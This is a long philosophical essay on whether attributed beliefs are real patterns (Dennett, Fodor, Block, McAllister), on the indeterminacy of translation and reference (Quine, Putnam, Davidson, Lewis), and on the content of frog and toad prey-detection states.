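Suppose Jones and Brown bet on the next dot in a noisy frame. Jones predicts a bar-code pattern and expects to be wrong a third of the time. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he uses a more complicated rule and expects to be wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Brown may claim that his pattern is the real one. Jones can reply that his rule is quicker, so he can place more bets, and that he would be broke if his pattern were an illusion. Dennett thinks both patterns are real and that the choice between them depends on how much is lost through errors and how much calculation each rule requires.

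Brown makes fewer mistakes than Jones here, but in Dennett's more important example they do equally well. Brown and Jones each interpret a woman called Ella, attributing slightly different beliefs and desires to her. On 1,000 occasions, she does one of two things. Brown and Jones make the same prediction 900 times and are right in 800 of these cases. They disagree about the other 100, and each is right about 50 of them. Each therefore predicts 850 choices correctly and treats a partly different set of 150 as noise.

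Brown and Jones can disagree about something as serious as whether Ella will decide to kill herself. If Brown predicts that she will and she does, he was right on this occasion, but Jones can put his own mistake down to noise, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted her dinner order. The evidence will favour Brown in the last seconds before she acts, and a close enough study of her brain might have favoured him earlier. Dennett replies that anyone who studied her at that level would have left the intentional stance. He concludes that there may be no fact about which interpretation gives Ella's real beliefs.

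This requires that there be no pattern in which interpreter wins the bets. If Brown were always right about work and Jones about family, we could combine their interpretations and do better than either. Without such a pattern, someone who consulted both would learn when not to bet but would have no reason to prefer Brown's attributions to Jones's. An interpreter can also simply be wrong. If Jones has to say that Ella mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates, and then has to invent a reason for the mistake, we should give up his interpretation.

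Dennett has shown at most that such a tie between interpretations is possible. In *True Believers* he calls radically different but equally good interpretations "practically negligible" for human beings. He compares interpreting a person to breaking a code, where a longer message makes it less likely that two unrelated solutions will both make sense. Brown and Jones agree about most of what Ella does, so their case is milder and perhaps more common. But it also depends on the assumption that nothing inside Ella could break the tie.

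### Fodor's demand for an inner mechanism

Jerry Fodor rejects that assumption. As Dennett presents him, he holds that beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in behaviour also exists, more clearly, in the brain. He expects it to take the form of sentences in a language of thought. On this view, slips and other accidents obscure the pattern in behaviour, just as Dennett's program added noise to perfect bars. If Fodor is right, something in Ella's brain might show that Brown's interpretation was the correct one.

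Dennett answers with a second set of frames. The program scattered dots most thickly around five centre lines, which gave blurred bands. It then repeatedly picked narrow strips of three dots at random and gave all the dots in each strip the colour of the majority. The bands turned into bars with fairly sharp edges, although the scattering process had no such edges. Dennett thinks that putting our convictions into words sharpens them in a similar way. A brain can also follow good rules of reasoning without containing a statement of them, just as a bird's wing contains no statement of the principles of aerodynamics.

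We can test what difference a belief makes without knowing how the brain stores it. This is a reply to the worry that a mere pattern in behaviour could not cause anything. Dennett's example is a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window. The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing its message will affect the crowd more than changing its colour.

This is a good reply to the claim that beliefs would be unreal without inner sentences, but it doesn't show that there are no inner sentences. In *True Believers*, Dennett expected some loose version of the language of thought hypothesis to prove correct. The brain is finite, yet it can keep learning new words and theories, and human language is the only model we have of how a finite system could represent so much. He insists only that the hypothesis is a separate empirical claim. Inner sentences also wouldn't be enough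 to settle what Ella believes, because we would still have to say what each one meant.

### A machine that looks up its answers

Ned Block objects in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, yet one could be intelligent and the other have no intelligence at all, because they process information differently. His example is a machine whose programmers have listed every possible one-hour conversation in which one speaker sounds like a sensible person. Each time somebody types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and prints the next line.

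Dennett's definition seems to make Block's machine a believer, because we could predict it well by asking what a sensible person would say. Yet the machine only looks up lines its programmers have approved. MIT's *24.09x Minds and Machines* (2015) restates Block's view with a more everyday case, in which the same movements may be throwing if they have one mental cause and a dance to get the ants off if they have another.

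One reply is that nobody could build the machine. Suppose that the person typing has only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, which is far too few, and that the conversation has thirty turns. The list must then cover 10⁹⁰ conversations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Dennett notes in *True Believers* that, in general, small additions to what a system can do tend to multiply its internal complexity. Any machine we could build to talk sensibly for an hour would have to work out its answers more efficiently. Behaviour is therefore good evidence of what goes on inside. But this doesn't answer Block, who was asking what intelligence is, because a machine that nobody could build can still be a counterexample to a definition.

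Hanoch Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. Ben-Yami compares the machine to a man reciting love poetry that someone else whispers to him. This suggests that the pattern in the machine's answers is real but the beliefs behind it are the programmers'.

That seems to me the most natural thing to say about the machine, but to say it, Dennett would have to give up the claim that being predictable from the intentional stance is all there is to being a believer. Who chose the machine's answers is a fact about its history, and it need not affect how well an interpretation predicts the next answer. If such facts don't matter, Dennett has to accept that the machine has beliefs.

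### If any pattern is real, are they all?

McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, objects that Dennett has no way to exclude any pattern as unreal. We can subtract any pattern we like from a set of data and call the remainder noise. Oceanographers, for example, find a bulge in sea level at the equator, which they attribute to the Earth's rotation, and broad hills and valleys, which they attribute to differences in gravity. Someone studying one of these patterns treats the other as part of the noise. McAllister argues that we could do the same with any pattern, however odd, and that something in the world must have caused that part of the data too. He concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

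If he is right, it means very little to call a belief a real pattern. Ella's behaviour would contain the pattern of someone who believes she is Napoleon, just with a lot of noise.

McAllister rejects both tests for real patterns that he finds in Dennett, prediction and compression. He thinks prediction can't separate real patterns from spurious ones, because a pattern that fits new data badly is still present in them with more noise, and any limit on the noise would be arbitrary. He also thinks compression fails, because one cause can leave the same trace in the data from two experiments, but the trace may help compress the data only in the first because other causes have changed in the second.

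But Dennett's limit isn't arbitrary, because it is a matter of fact whether a description is shorter than the listing and whether a gambler does better than chance. Describing a clean frame of bar code as a chessboard would get about half the dots wrong, so it would save no space. The two experiments are a problem only if a real pattern has to be the trace of a particular cause. For Dennett, a pattern is real in a particular body of data and can be absent from another with the same cause, as bar code is absent from the frame with 50 per cent noise.

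McAllister's claim that every pattern has some cause is also compatible with most attributions being false. Santa Fe Institute's *Really real patterns* describes researchers who, as a warning against reading too much into brain-scan data, scanned a dead salmon and found a signal that correlated with taking another person's perspective. The signal had a cause, but it would be false to attribute thoughts about other people to the salmon.

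Others have proposed stricter tests. In *Really Real Patterns* (2022), Tyler Millhouse tests a pattern by the length of the shortest program that could interpret the system as having it, which should count against interpretations that need a long list of special instructions. Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, points out that scientists accept an object when independent kinds of measurement agree about it. Atoms were generally accepted after very different methods gave the same number of them in a given amount of matter. Dots on a grid give us only one kind of data, but we can compare what the woman says about her keycard with where she looks for it. McAllister has rejected a similar test in earlier work.

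None of this breaks the tie between interpretations of Ella. Ladyman and Don Ross once proposed a definition that, as McAllister reads it, counts only the most economical pattern in a body of data as real. This might exclude Jones's rule for the dots, but it gives no reason to choose between two equally economical interpretations of Ella.

### Mild realism

Dennett calls his position mild realism and places it in the middle of five views. Fodor's realism is the strongest, because it requires inner sentences. Donald Davidson's view is the next strongest. He accepts that two interpretations can be equally good, but he compares them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks this comparison doesn't cover cases like Ella's, where the two interpreters make different predictions.

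Richard Rorty, who is less of a realist about beliefs than Dennett, holds that the pattern we describe by attributing beliefs exists only in the observer's interpretation. Dennett asks him how the intentional stance then differs from astrology, whose believers also see patterns everywhere. Dennett answers that people have got rich by selling astrological patterns, but nobody has by betting on them. Paul Churchland denies that beliefs exist, because he expects neuroscience to find a much better pattern. Dennett allows that this could happen, but he thinks a description with far fewer errors may be too cumbersome to replace the one we have.

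Fictionalism is harder to distinguish from Dennett's view than any of these, because he himself compares attributions to idealised models. Engineers use Newton's mechanics although Einstein's is more accurate, and economists pretend that buyers are perfectly rational. We usually call such models false but useful. A fictionalist could accept everything Dennett says about compression and still say that, strictly speaking, Ella has no beliefs.

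Fictionalists and Dennett disagree about what an attribution means. A fictionalist thinks that "Ella believes that it is raining" is true only if Ella has some definite inner state, which she lacks. Dennett thinks the sentence is literally true if the belief is part of the interpretation that best predicts her behaviour. His reading fits ordinary practice better, since we are confident about what people believe without knowing anything about their brains. But many of us would hesitate to say that Block's machine believes anything, which suggests that we care about how a system produces its behaviour.

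Dennett doesn't try to settle whether these beliefs are real with a general theory of what exists. At the end of *Real Patterns*, he leaves others to decide whether he is a realist or an instrumentalist. In *Back from the Drawing Board* (1993), he says he is "shy about drawing ultimate conclusions about Reality" and prefers to rely on the standard scientific picture of the world.

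## Rival interpretations of the same behaviour

Brown and Jones made different predictions about Ella, but W. V. Quine argued that two interpretations could agree about everything a speaker says, or would say in other circumstances, and still disagree about what she means. If he is right, every speaker can be interpreted in rival ways that no further observation could decide between.

### The linguist and the rabbit

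Quine's best-known example, from 1960, is a linguist who wants to translate a language unrelated to any she knows, without an interpreter. Quine called this task radical translation. A rabbit runs past, a local man says "Gavagai", and she writes down "Rabbit" as a guess. She tests it by asking him "Gavagai?" in other situations and noting whether he agrees. She also has to guess his words for "yes" and "no". Quine suggested that one way to identify them is to repeat the man's own remarks to him, since he should usually agree with those.

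Suppose the guess holds up, and the man accepts "Gavagai" whenever the linguist would accept "Rabbit" and rejects it whenever she would reject "Rabbit". Quine grants that she has now found out something she could have been wrong about. As whole sentences, the two have the same stimulus meaning, that is, the same sensory stimulations lead people to accept or reject them. The difficulty comes when she treats "gavagai" as a noun and asks which things it is true of.

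"Gavagai" most obviously means "rabbit", but the man would say it on the same occasions if it were true of undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear still on the rabbit, or of rabbit stages, which are short stretches of a rabbit's existence. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are a part and a stage of it. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of it and at its present stage.

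The linguist might instead point to the ear, then to a foot, and ask, "Is this gavagai the same as that gavagai?" The ear and the foot are different parts, so if the man says yes, "gavagai" seems to mean "rabbit". But this assumes that she has translated "is the same as" correctly. If the man's phrase means "is part of the same rabbit as", he should say yes even if "gavagai" means "rabbit part". Similarly, if she points to the rabbit now and again a minute later and he says yes, "gavagai" could still mean "rabbit stage", because the phrase could mean "is a stage of the same animal as". Quine thinks we can always keep any of the three translations of "gavagai" if we adjust our translations of the man's words for sameness and number, his plural endings and so on.

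This gives us rival translations that fit everything the man would say. To conclude that there is no fact about which is right, Quine needs the further premise that nothing fixes meaning except people's dispositions to speech, that is, what they would say, accept or reject in various circumstances. *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) quotes a later statement of this premise, in which he says that whether two expressions are alike in meaning has an answer only so far as these dispositions, known or unknown, settle it. Since they don't settle whether "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", the premise implies that there is no fact about which it means.

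Quine accepts that translation is possible. A working linguist will choose "rabbit", on the principle that people probably have a short word for the whole animal and a longer phrase for its parts. Quine thinks this is a sensible rule for translators but not a discovery about the speaker. He also admits that he can't produce two complete rival manuals for a real language, because the second would take as much work as the first. His claim that suitable adjustments are always available therefore rests on small examples and on his view of how little the evidence could determine.

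Quine came to prefer another argument, which doesn't depend on the rabbit example. Suppose two theories of the world, A and B, agree about everything anyone could observe but disagree about what lies behind it. Two translators who both believe A could then translate the same foreign physicist differently, one as a believer in A and the other as a believer in B. This would be a more serious kind of indeterminacy, because one of the physicist's sentences could be true on one translation and false on the other. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Kirk objects that the argument works only if correct translation requires nothing more than matching the sentences about observable events, which is close to what Quine was trying to prove.

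### Moving every word at once

Ears and rabbit stages are at least closely related to rabbits. Hilary Putnam argued more generally that a word could refer to anything at all without changing which sentences are true. A world with three objects is enough to illustrate this.

Suppose that 1 and 2 are dogs and 3 is a cat. "Rex" names 1, "Felix" names 3, and "dog" is true of 1 and 2. Rex has chased Felix, and there has been no other chasing, so "chased" is true only of the pair (1, 3). We now replace 1 with 2, 2 with 3, and 3 with 1. On the new interpretation, "Rex" names 2, "Felix" names 1, "dog" is true of 2 and 3, and "chased" is true only of the pair (2, 1).

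| Sentence | Ordinary interpretation | New interpretation | Both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rex is a dog | Is 1 among 1 and 2? | Is 2 among 2 and 3? | true |
| Felix is a dog | Is 3 among 1 and 2? | Is 1 among 2 and 3? | false |
| Rex chased Felix | Is (1, 3) the pair (1, 3)? | Is (2, 1) the pair (2, 1)? | true |
| Everything is a dog | No, 3 is missing | No, 1 is missing | false |

To see why this always works, write π(a) for the object that replaces a, and π(F) for the set we get by replacing every member of F. Since π never puts one object in place of two,

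a ∈ F if and only if π(a) ∈ π(F).

Simple sentences therefore keep their truth values, including those about pairs of objects. The truth value of a sentence built with "not", "and" or "or" depends only on the truth values of its parts, so these sentences don't change either. Sentences with "everything" and "something" also keep their truth values, however many objects there are, because π reaches every object and we check the same objects in a different order.

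Suppose one interpretation takes "Rex" to refer to 1, and a rival takes it to refer to 2, which replaces 1. Both can fit the speaker's use of "Rex is a dog" if the rival also takes "dog" to be true of whatever replaces a dog. The speaker would stop saying the sentence if 1 turned out to be a fox, and the rival interpretation allows for this. 2 would no longer replace a dog, so the sentence would be false on both interpretations. Donald Davidson has a similar example. We can take "Rome" to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome, as long as we also take "is a city in Italy" to be true of areas 100 miles south of cities in Italy.

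This matters less for belief, at least if the content of a belief is simply the circumstances in which it would be true. According to Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* (2023), Lewis treated such coarse-grained contents as fundamental and thought that ordinary reports of belief use finer ones. On the coarse-grained view, "a rabbit is nearby" and "an undetached rabbit part is nearby" give a belief the same content, because neither could be true without the other. The two attributions are incompatible only if content includes which things the belief is about. So the permutation and the rabbit parts cast doubt on whether the man's belief is about rabbits in particular, but not on whether it would be true in some definite circumstances.

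### The ketch and the yawl

Davidson gave the interpreter a different task, which was to say in which circumstances each of a speaker's sentences would be true. He called this radical interpretation. At the start, the interpreter doesn't know what the speaker means or, in any detail, what he believes. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson argues that she has to work out both at once. With a speaker, then, we have to choose between combinations of belief and meaning as well as between combinations of belief and desire, as we did with the agent in the corridor.

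Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, illustrates rival interpretations with two kinds of sailing boat. Ketches and yawls both have a small second mast, but in different positions. Suppose a ketch sails by and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have misjudged the position of the mast and formed a false belief. But if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more likely uses "yawl" for the boats you call ketches, and his belief about this one is true. Your only evidence is that he holds a sentence true, which depends on both what he means by it and what he believes.

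You could ask him where the small mast is on a yawl. If he describes a ketch, he probably uses "yawl" differently from you. But his answer is another sentence that he holds true, and it helps only if you know what he means by "mast" and "behind". In practice you do, because you assume that nearly all his words mean what yours do, but a radical interpreter can't start from that assumption.

Davidson's solution is the principle of charity. The interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is right about most things. She takes each sentence to be true in the circumstances that, as far as she can tell, hold when he accepts it. If he accepts "Es regnet" when it is raining near him and not otherwise, she supposes that it is true if and only if it is raining. Later she can attribute mistakes to him where she can explain them, for example if he may have heard a lawn sprinkler and taken it for rain.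 Davidson says that "charity is forced on us", because until we have matched most of a speaker's sentences with circumstances, nothing he says can count as a mistake.

The principle of charity alone does not settle what a sentence means. "Der Schnee ist weiss" would come out true whether we took it to mean that snow is white or that grass is green. The interpreter can rule out the second reading by comparing the many sentences in which the speaker uses each word. The speaker uses "Schnee" when there is snow around, and not when talking about lawns.

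Some choices of interpretation remain even then. Suppose a woman says that emeralds are blue. We can take her to mean green by "blue" and to believe, truly, that emeralds are green, or to mean blue and to believe, falsely, that emeralds are blue. Unlike the permutation, this choice affects whether her belief is true. Davidson holds that nothing settles the choice, but he compares such rival interpretations to different temperature scales and doesn't conclude that there are no facts about meaning.

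The two interpretations of the emerald case are probably not really tied. If the woman also calls grass and frogs blue, and sorts emeralds with them rather than with the sky, the second interpretation has to attribute a new mistake to her for every green thing she sees. Charity would then clearly favour the first. A tie is more plausible if she misapplies the word only occasionally, to stones that other people also find hard to classify.

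### All the facts about Karl

Davidson's interpreter relies on what the speaker says and accepts, whereas Lewis's can use all the physical facts about the speaker. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that internal mechanisms can therefore play a part in Lewis's version but not in Davidson's. Someone who thinks that facts about the speaker's brain settle what "gavagai" means can object that Quine left those facts out, but can't object to Lewis on the same grounds.

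To get from the physical facts to Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings, Lewis proposes six principles, which he takes to be part of our common-sense understanding of people:

- *Charity*: Karl believes what he ought to believe and desires what he ought to desire.
- *Rationalisation*: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- *Truthfulness*: he and the people he talks to try to say only what is true, and expect this of each other.
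- *Generativity*: the meanings of his sentences follow from a finite and reasonably simple set of rules.
- *Manifestation*: his beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say.
- *Triangle*: his beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

The right interpretation satisfies Lewis's principles as well as possible, though not necessarily perfectly. Lewis regards Davidson's problem as part of his own. Davidson starts from the sentences that Karl, the person being interpreted, holds true, and uses only charity, generativity and the triangle principle to work out what Karl means and believes.

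Lewis's principle of charity has us attribute to Karl, the person being interpreted, the beliefs we would have if we had had his evidence, including the mistaken ones. This is more forgiving than requiring him to agree with us. Stich complained that Dennett required perfect rationality, but Lewis does not. Elliott quotes letters and later papers in which Lewis asks only that Karl be rational enough to make sense more often than not.

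Suppose the friend at the harbour calls a ketch a "yawl" because he learned the word from a book that mislabelled a picture of a ketch. This explains his remark whether he has a false belief about what sort of boat a yawl is or has picked up a private meaning for the word. It would help to know whether he wants to use the word as other people do. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis concedes that he had stated the problem too individualistically, as if Karl, the person being interpreted, were a unique being. But even the facts about other people may not settle every case. As Elliott explains, Lewis thought that common-sense psychology gives few definite answers about unusual cases, and he accepted the resulting indeterminacy.

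Lewis did not accept radical indeterminacy. If someone found two interpretations that satisfied all six principles perfectly and gave Karl completely different beliefs, Lewis would conclude that he had left a principle out. This is reasonable, though it may look like a refusal to let anything count against him, because we are surely more certain that Karl doesn't believe he is a teapot than that Lewis's list is complete. Lewis was more willing to accept indeterminacy about "gavagai". He thought that a tribe's language could be given a good grammar on which the word is true of lasting rabbits and another on which it is true of their time-slices, "and that's that".

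### Is it only a lack of evidence?

Noam Chomsky accepts that rival translations could fit all the evidence, but he doesn't think anything follows about meaning. He argues that every scientific theory goes beyond its evidence, and we don't conclude from this that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that translation faces a second difficulty, which remains even after we have chosen a theory of nature and so settled the facts about trees. Two linguists who agree about the whole of nature could still translate "gavagai" differently.

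Whether this is a good reply depends on which parts of nature are relevant to meaning. Quine considers the suggestion that a bilingual speaker has the correct translation somewhere in his nerves. He answers that a second bilingual could have a different translation scheme in hers, although the two would say the same things within each language and differ only when they translated. So they can differ physically without differing in what they say in either language. But to conclude that this difference is irrelevant to meaning, we would already have to assume that only speech matters.

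Chomsky's objection shows that Quine has not yet justified the step from "speech doesn't settle what 'gavagai' means" to "nothing settles it". But the objection doesn't rule out any translation, however strange, and anyone who resists Quine's step still has to say what else could settle the meaning. John Searle thinks each of us knows in our own case that we mean rabbits and not rabbit parts, whereas Saul Kripke's problem about rules raises the possibility that nothing in a person's mind or past fixes what she means.

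### White rabbits and white tails

Gareth Evans attacked an earlier step, the claim that we can always adjust the rest of the translation. Roughly, his argument relies on how nouns combine with adjectives. Suppose "blap" seems to be the man's word for white. He says "blap gavagai" when he sees a white rabbit but not when he sees a brown rabbit with a white tail. If "gavagai" meant "undetached rabbit part", he should say "blap gavagai" both times, since the tail is a white rabbit part.

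A defender of the rival translation has to change "blap" as well. "Part of a white rabbit" works here, but the man also calls clouds and huts blap. "Part of something white" covers the huts but fails again for the brown rabbit, because the tip of its tail is both a rabbit part and part of something white, the tail. The defender can still say that "blap" means "part of a white rabbit" next to "gavagai" and "white" everywhere else. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard back Quine on this point, because some alternative will always fit what the man says, however odd or complicated.

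Defenders of indeterminacy are probably right that we can always find a rival interpretation that fits a speaker's behaviour. But a speaker who knows the word "blap", which seems to mean "white", can understand it with a noun he has never heard it with, and this is easier to explain if "blap" has one meaning. If an interpretation has to explain such abilities, it should avoid special rules for combining "blap" with "gavagai". This is a good reason to reject "undetached rabbit part" as a translation of "gavagai", since a white rabbit can have parts that aren't white. It is a weaker reason to reject "rabbit stage", because every stage of a white rabbit is itself white.

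Evans's argument does not work against the permutation. Suppose "white" is true only of 1, so 1 is the only white dog. After the replacement, "white" is true of 2, "dog" is true of 2 and 3, and "white dog" is true of 2. Each word keeps a single meaning in all its combinations, and no special rules are needed.

### Natural properties

The permuted interpretation seems wrong because it makes "dog" true of a dog and a cat. Lewis came to think that this counts against the interpretation itself. He calls a property natural if the things that have it really are alike, as pieces of gold are, rather than having only a description in common. He takes it as a basic fact that some properties are more natural than others. On his view, an interpretation is better, other things being equal, if the properties it assigns to a speaker's words are more natural. Lewis calls such properties more eligible to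 be meant, and the idea is often called reference magnetism.

Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue" is a clearer example than the dog and the cat. It applies to green things up to some time t and to blue things after that. Before t, nobody can tell from how people have used the word "green" whether they mean green or grue. Lewis would say they mean green, because green things resemble one another in a way that grue things don't.

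Putnam objected that any such constraint is only more words, which we can reinterpret along with the rest. If we insist that "dog" must refer to a natural property, for example, he can reinterpret "natural" so that the sentence comes out true on the permuted interpretation too. But Putnam mistakes Lewis's requirement, which is that the things "dog" is true of must actually be alike. Reinterpreting a word can make the sentence "dogs form a natural kind" come out true, but it can't make a dog and a cat more alike.

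Naturalness counts against most permutations, Davidson's areas south of Rome and grue, and it favours "rabbit" over "undetached rabbit part". It is not always enough in a world as small as the one in our example. If we swap only 1 and 2, "Rex" names the wrong dog, but "dog" is still true of the same two animals. We can fault the swap only because "chased" would now be true of 2 and 3, although 2 chased nothing, or because 1, not 2, led people to use the name. Lewis also counts such causal connections.

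The claim that meaning favours natural properties needs explaining, because people often talk about things like bank holidays, which have little in common except being marked in a calendar. Robert Williams's defence of radical interpretation suggests one explanation. In *Gavagai again*, Williams (2008) examined Quine's claim that rabbits, their temporal slices and their undetached parts all give workable schemes of interpretation. His more recent work, as Chalmers summarises it, combines teleosemantics for perception with interpretation for thought. Perceptual states get their contents from their biological functions, and the right interpretation of a person's beliefs and desires is the one on which she responds most reasonably to what she perceives.

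An interpreter should attribute beliefs that are reasonable as well as consistent. Suppose Karl has seen hundreds of emeralds before a time t, and all of them were green. He could consistently conclude that all emeralds are grue, and so expect those he sees after t to be blue, but that would be a bizarre conclusion. We should therefore take him to believe that all emeralds are green. On this view, natural properties matter because reasonable people use them to generalise from what they have seen. It is less clear that the view rules out beliefs about rabbit stages. An interpreter who attributes such beliefs to Karl can also attribute sensible expectations about which stages will follow which, and Karl would then be as reasonable as the rest of us.

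### A hare on the island

All these rivals are rather artificial, and a translator would never consider most of them. Suppose instead that the man lives on an island with many rabbits and no hares, and has never heard of a hare. "Gavagai" could mean "rabbit", or it could mean something like "hare-like animal", which would be true of both rabbits and hares.

The linguist could bring a hare to the island. If the man immediately says "Gavagai", he may mean "hare-like animal", or he may mean "rabbit" and have mistaken the hare for one, in which case he might take the word back after a closer look. But if he hesitates, and his answer depends on how the linguist puts the question or which rabbit he saw last, his dispositions favour neither translation.

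The replies to Quine help little here. Chomsky can say that there may be a fact we haven't found, but it is hard to see where to look for it, since nothing in the man's life has required him to tell rabbits from hares. Both translations make "gavagai" true of whole animals, so the word combines with "blap" in the same way under both. "Rabbit" is not clearly the more natural translation either, because zoologists put rabbits and hares in the same family, Leporidae. And the man is equally reasonable whether he believes that a rabbit ran past or that a hare-like animal did.

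If a hare runs past in poor light and the man thinks "gavagai", his belief is true on one interpretation and false on the other, so the two interpretations differ even if contents are coarse-grained. This also isn't just a borderline case of our own words, because we can tell hares from rabbits.

Nick Bostrom argues in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* that indeterminacy comes in degrees and is probably not very great. The island example supports this. We have no doubt that the man's belief is about an animal, or that it would be false if a parrot had flown past. The question that remains open is narrow, and the man has never had a reason to consider it, much like the question whether a card in the car is at home. On Williams's view, there could still be an answer if the man's perceptual states already distinguished rabbits from hares. The answer would then depend on how exactly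 a biological function can fix what a perceptual state represents.

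## What the frog's visual state represents

Some theories of content hold that biological function determines what a perceptual state represents. Philosophers have tested these theories mainly on the frog, because its hunting is simple and biologists have traced much of the mechanism behind it. When a frog snaps at a lead pellet, the content of the state that made it snap settles whether it has made a perceptual mistake.

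### From the retina to the strike

Frogs hunt by sight but take little notice of anything that keeps still. *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959) reports that a frog will starve to death surrounded by food that doesn't move, and will leap at any object the size of an insect or a worm if it moves like one. Earlier physiologists had studied the frog's retina with small spots of light. Lettvin and colleagues suspected that the nerve fibres leaving the eye might respond to particular kinds of object, which spots of light would not reveal, so they showed frogs things a frog would eat or flee from, as well as geometrical shapes.

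They placed the frog's eye at the centre of a grey aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across and used a magnet on the outside to move small objects over its inner surface. They recorded from single fibres in the optic nerve, or from the ends of the fibres in the optic tectum, the main visual area of the frog's brain. They measured each object by the angle it took up at the eye, so an object of one degree was about 3 millimetres long. Nearly all the fibres fell into four classes.

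| Class of fibre | Width of the area it responds to | What makes it fire |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast detector | about 2° | A sharp edge, moving or still, lighter or darker than the background |
| Convexity detector | somewhat larger, for example 7° | A small dark object with a curved edge that moves against the background |
| Moving-edge detector | about 12° | Any edge, but only while it moves |
| Dimming detector | about 15° | A fall in the amount of light |

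The convexity detectors interested Lettvin and colleagues most. Such a fibre responded to dark objects of 3° or less, and it went on firing if the object stopped inside its area. A tenth of a second of darkness ended the response for good. The fibre did not respond to a dark square 8° wide that entered side first, but it responded well if a corner came first. It also did not respond when the experimenters waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye. When they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, the fibre responded strongly, but the response disappeared when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together. Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

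Later work on toads suggests that the fibres from the eye explain only part of the animal's choice of prey. In *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*, Ewert summarises experiments on the common toad that he and his coworkers began in the early 1960s. They moved a black shape around the toad at a steady speed against a white background and counted how often the toad turned towards it in a set period, such as a minute. Toads treated a strip as prey when it moved along its length, like a worm, provided it was not too long, but not when it moved crosswise. This held whichever way the strip travelled.

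Ewert found this preference in a class of cells in the tectum called T5.2, but not in the fibres that leave the toad's eye. In freely moving toads, a T5.2 cell fired rapidly at a strip moving lengthwise, shortly before the toad turned towards it. When the strip moved crosswise, the cell fired only once or twice and the toad stayed still. *Behavior-Correlated Properties of Tectal Neurons in Freely Moving Toads* adds that the rate of firing depended on the toad's motivation and attention. The selectivity comes partly from the pretectum, a neighbouring area that inhibits the tectum. After the experimenters destroyed part of the pretectum, the cell fired strongly whichever way the strip moved, and the toad tried to catch anything that moved.

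Philosophers usually discuss a single state between the frog's eye and its tongue, which we can call the prey signal. Ewert's results suggest looking for it in the tectum rather than the optic nerve. Frogs may differ from toads in the details, since the preference for lengthwise movement is strongest in common toads and weakest in water frogs.

### When the frog is wrong

The main candidates for the content of the prey signal are that there is a fly nearby, that there is food nearby, that a small dark thing is moving nearby, and that a certain pattern of light has fallen on the retina. Suppose that five things can each cause the signal: a fly, an edible beetle, a lead pellet, a crow so far away that its image is as small as a fly's, and an electrode in the brain. The electrode is a realistic example, because Ewert could make toads hunt by stimulating the tectum when there was nothing to see.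 The table shows whether the signal would be true or false in each case.

| Content | Fly | Beetle | Pellet | Distant crow | Electrode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | true | false | false | false | false |
| Food | true | true | false | false | false |
| Small dark moving thing | true | true | true | false | false |
| Pattern on the retina | true | true | true | true | false |

If the frog's visual state means "food", it is false of a poisonous fly, but if it means "fly", it is true. The mistakes the frog makes under the "fly" interpretation therefore don't include all the mistakes it makes under the "food" interpretation.

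The disjunction problem arises because both flies and pellets cause the signal. If we say the signal means "fly", the frog is wrong about the pellet. But we could say it means "fly or pellet", and then the frog is right in both cases. We can keep adding alternatives until the content covers everything that could cause the signal, and then the frog would never be wrong.

Allen's *A Tale of Two Froggies* shows that the problem doesn't depend on the word "or". Let F be the causes of the signal that are good for the frog, and let G be the causes that are not. "F or G" then covers the same things as "whatever causes the signal", which has no "or" in it. So we need a reason to say that the signal represents anything narrower than the whole range of its causes.

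A separate problem is which part of the causal chain the signal represents. The fly reflects light, the light forms an image on the retina, and the image makes nerve fibres fire. Each of these events helps to produce the signal, so we have to explain why it represents the fly and not the image. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga calls this the horizontal problem. The vertical problem arises once we have decided that the signal is about the object in front of the frog. That object is a fly, an insect, a meal and a small dark thing, and we still have to say which of these the frog represents it as. Artiga uses dragonflies as his example, but the distinction applies equally to frogs.

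### Indication and asymmetric dependence

Fred Dretske starts from the idea that one thing can indicate another. A doorbell's ringing normally indicates that someone is pressing the button. If a short circuit makes the bell ring, the ringing doesn't indicate that anyone is pressing it, because a thing can indicate only what is true. To allow for error, Dretske holds that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, even when it fails to indicate it. We assign the doorbell its function, but Dretske thinks an animal's states can get theirs through learning, as the animal repeatedly meets the same kinds of thing.

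The prey signal depends little on learning. According to Ewert, toads can tell prey from other moving shapes as soon as they have changed from tadpoles, before they have caught anything. Dretske told Dennett that he didn't think there could be innate concepts or beliefs, so on his view the untrained toad has no belief about flies that could be false.

Toads do learn, however. Ewert reports that hand-fed toads become less selective and start to hunt shapes they would normally ignore or avoid. Suppose that some state in a hand-fed toad has acquired the function of indicating what came with its meals. A hand, food and a large moving object all came with them, and the training gives us no reason to pick one. Fodor also objects that any line between the learning period and what follows seems arbitrary. If a pellet sets off the state after the learning period, Dretske can call this an error, but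 if it had done so during that period, pellets would have been among the things the state was being trained to indicate. Dennett adds that if learning can give a state a function within one lifetime, natural selection should be able to do the same over many generations.

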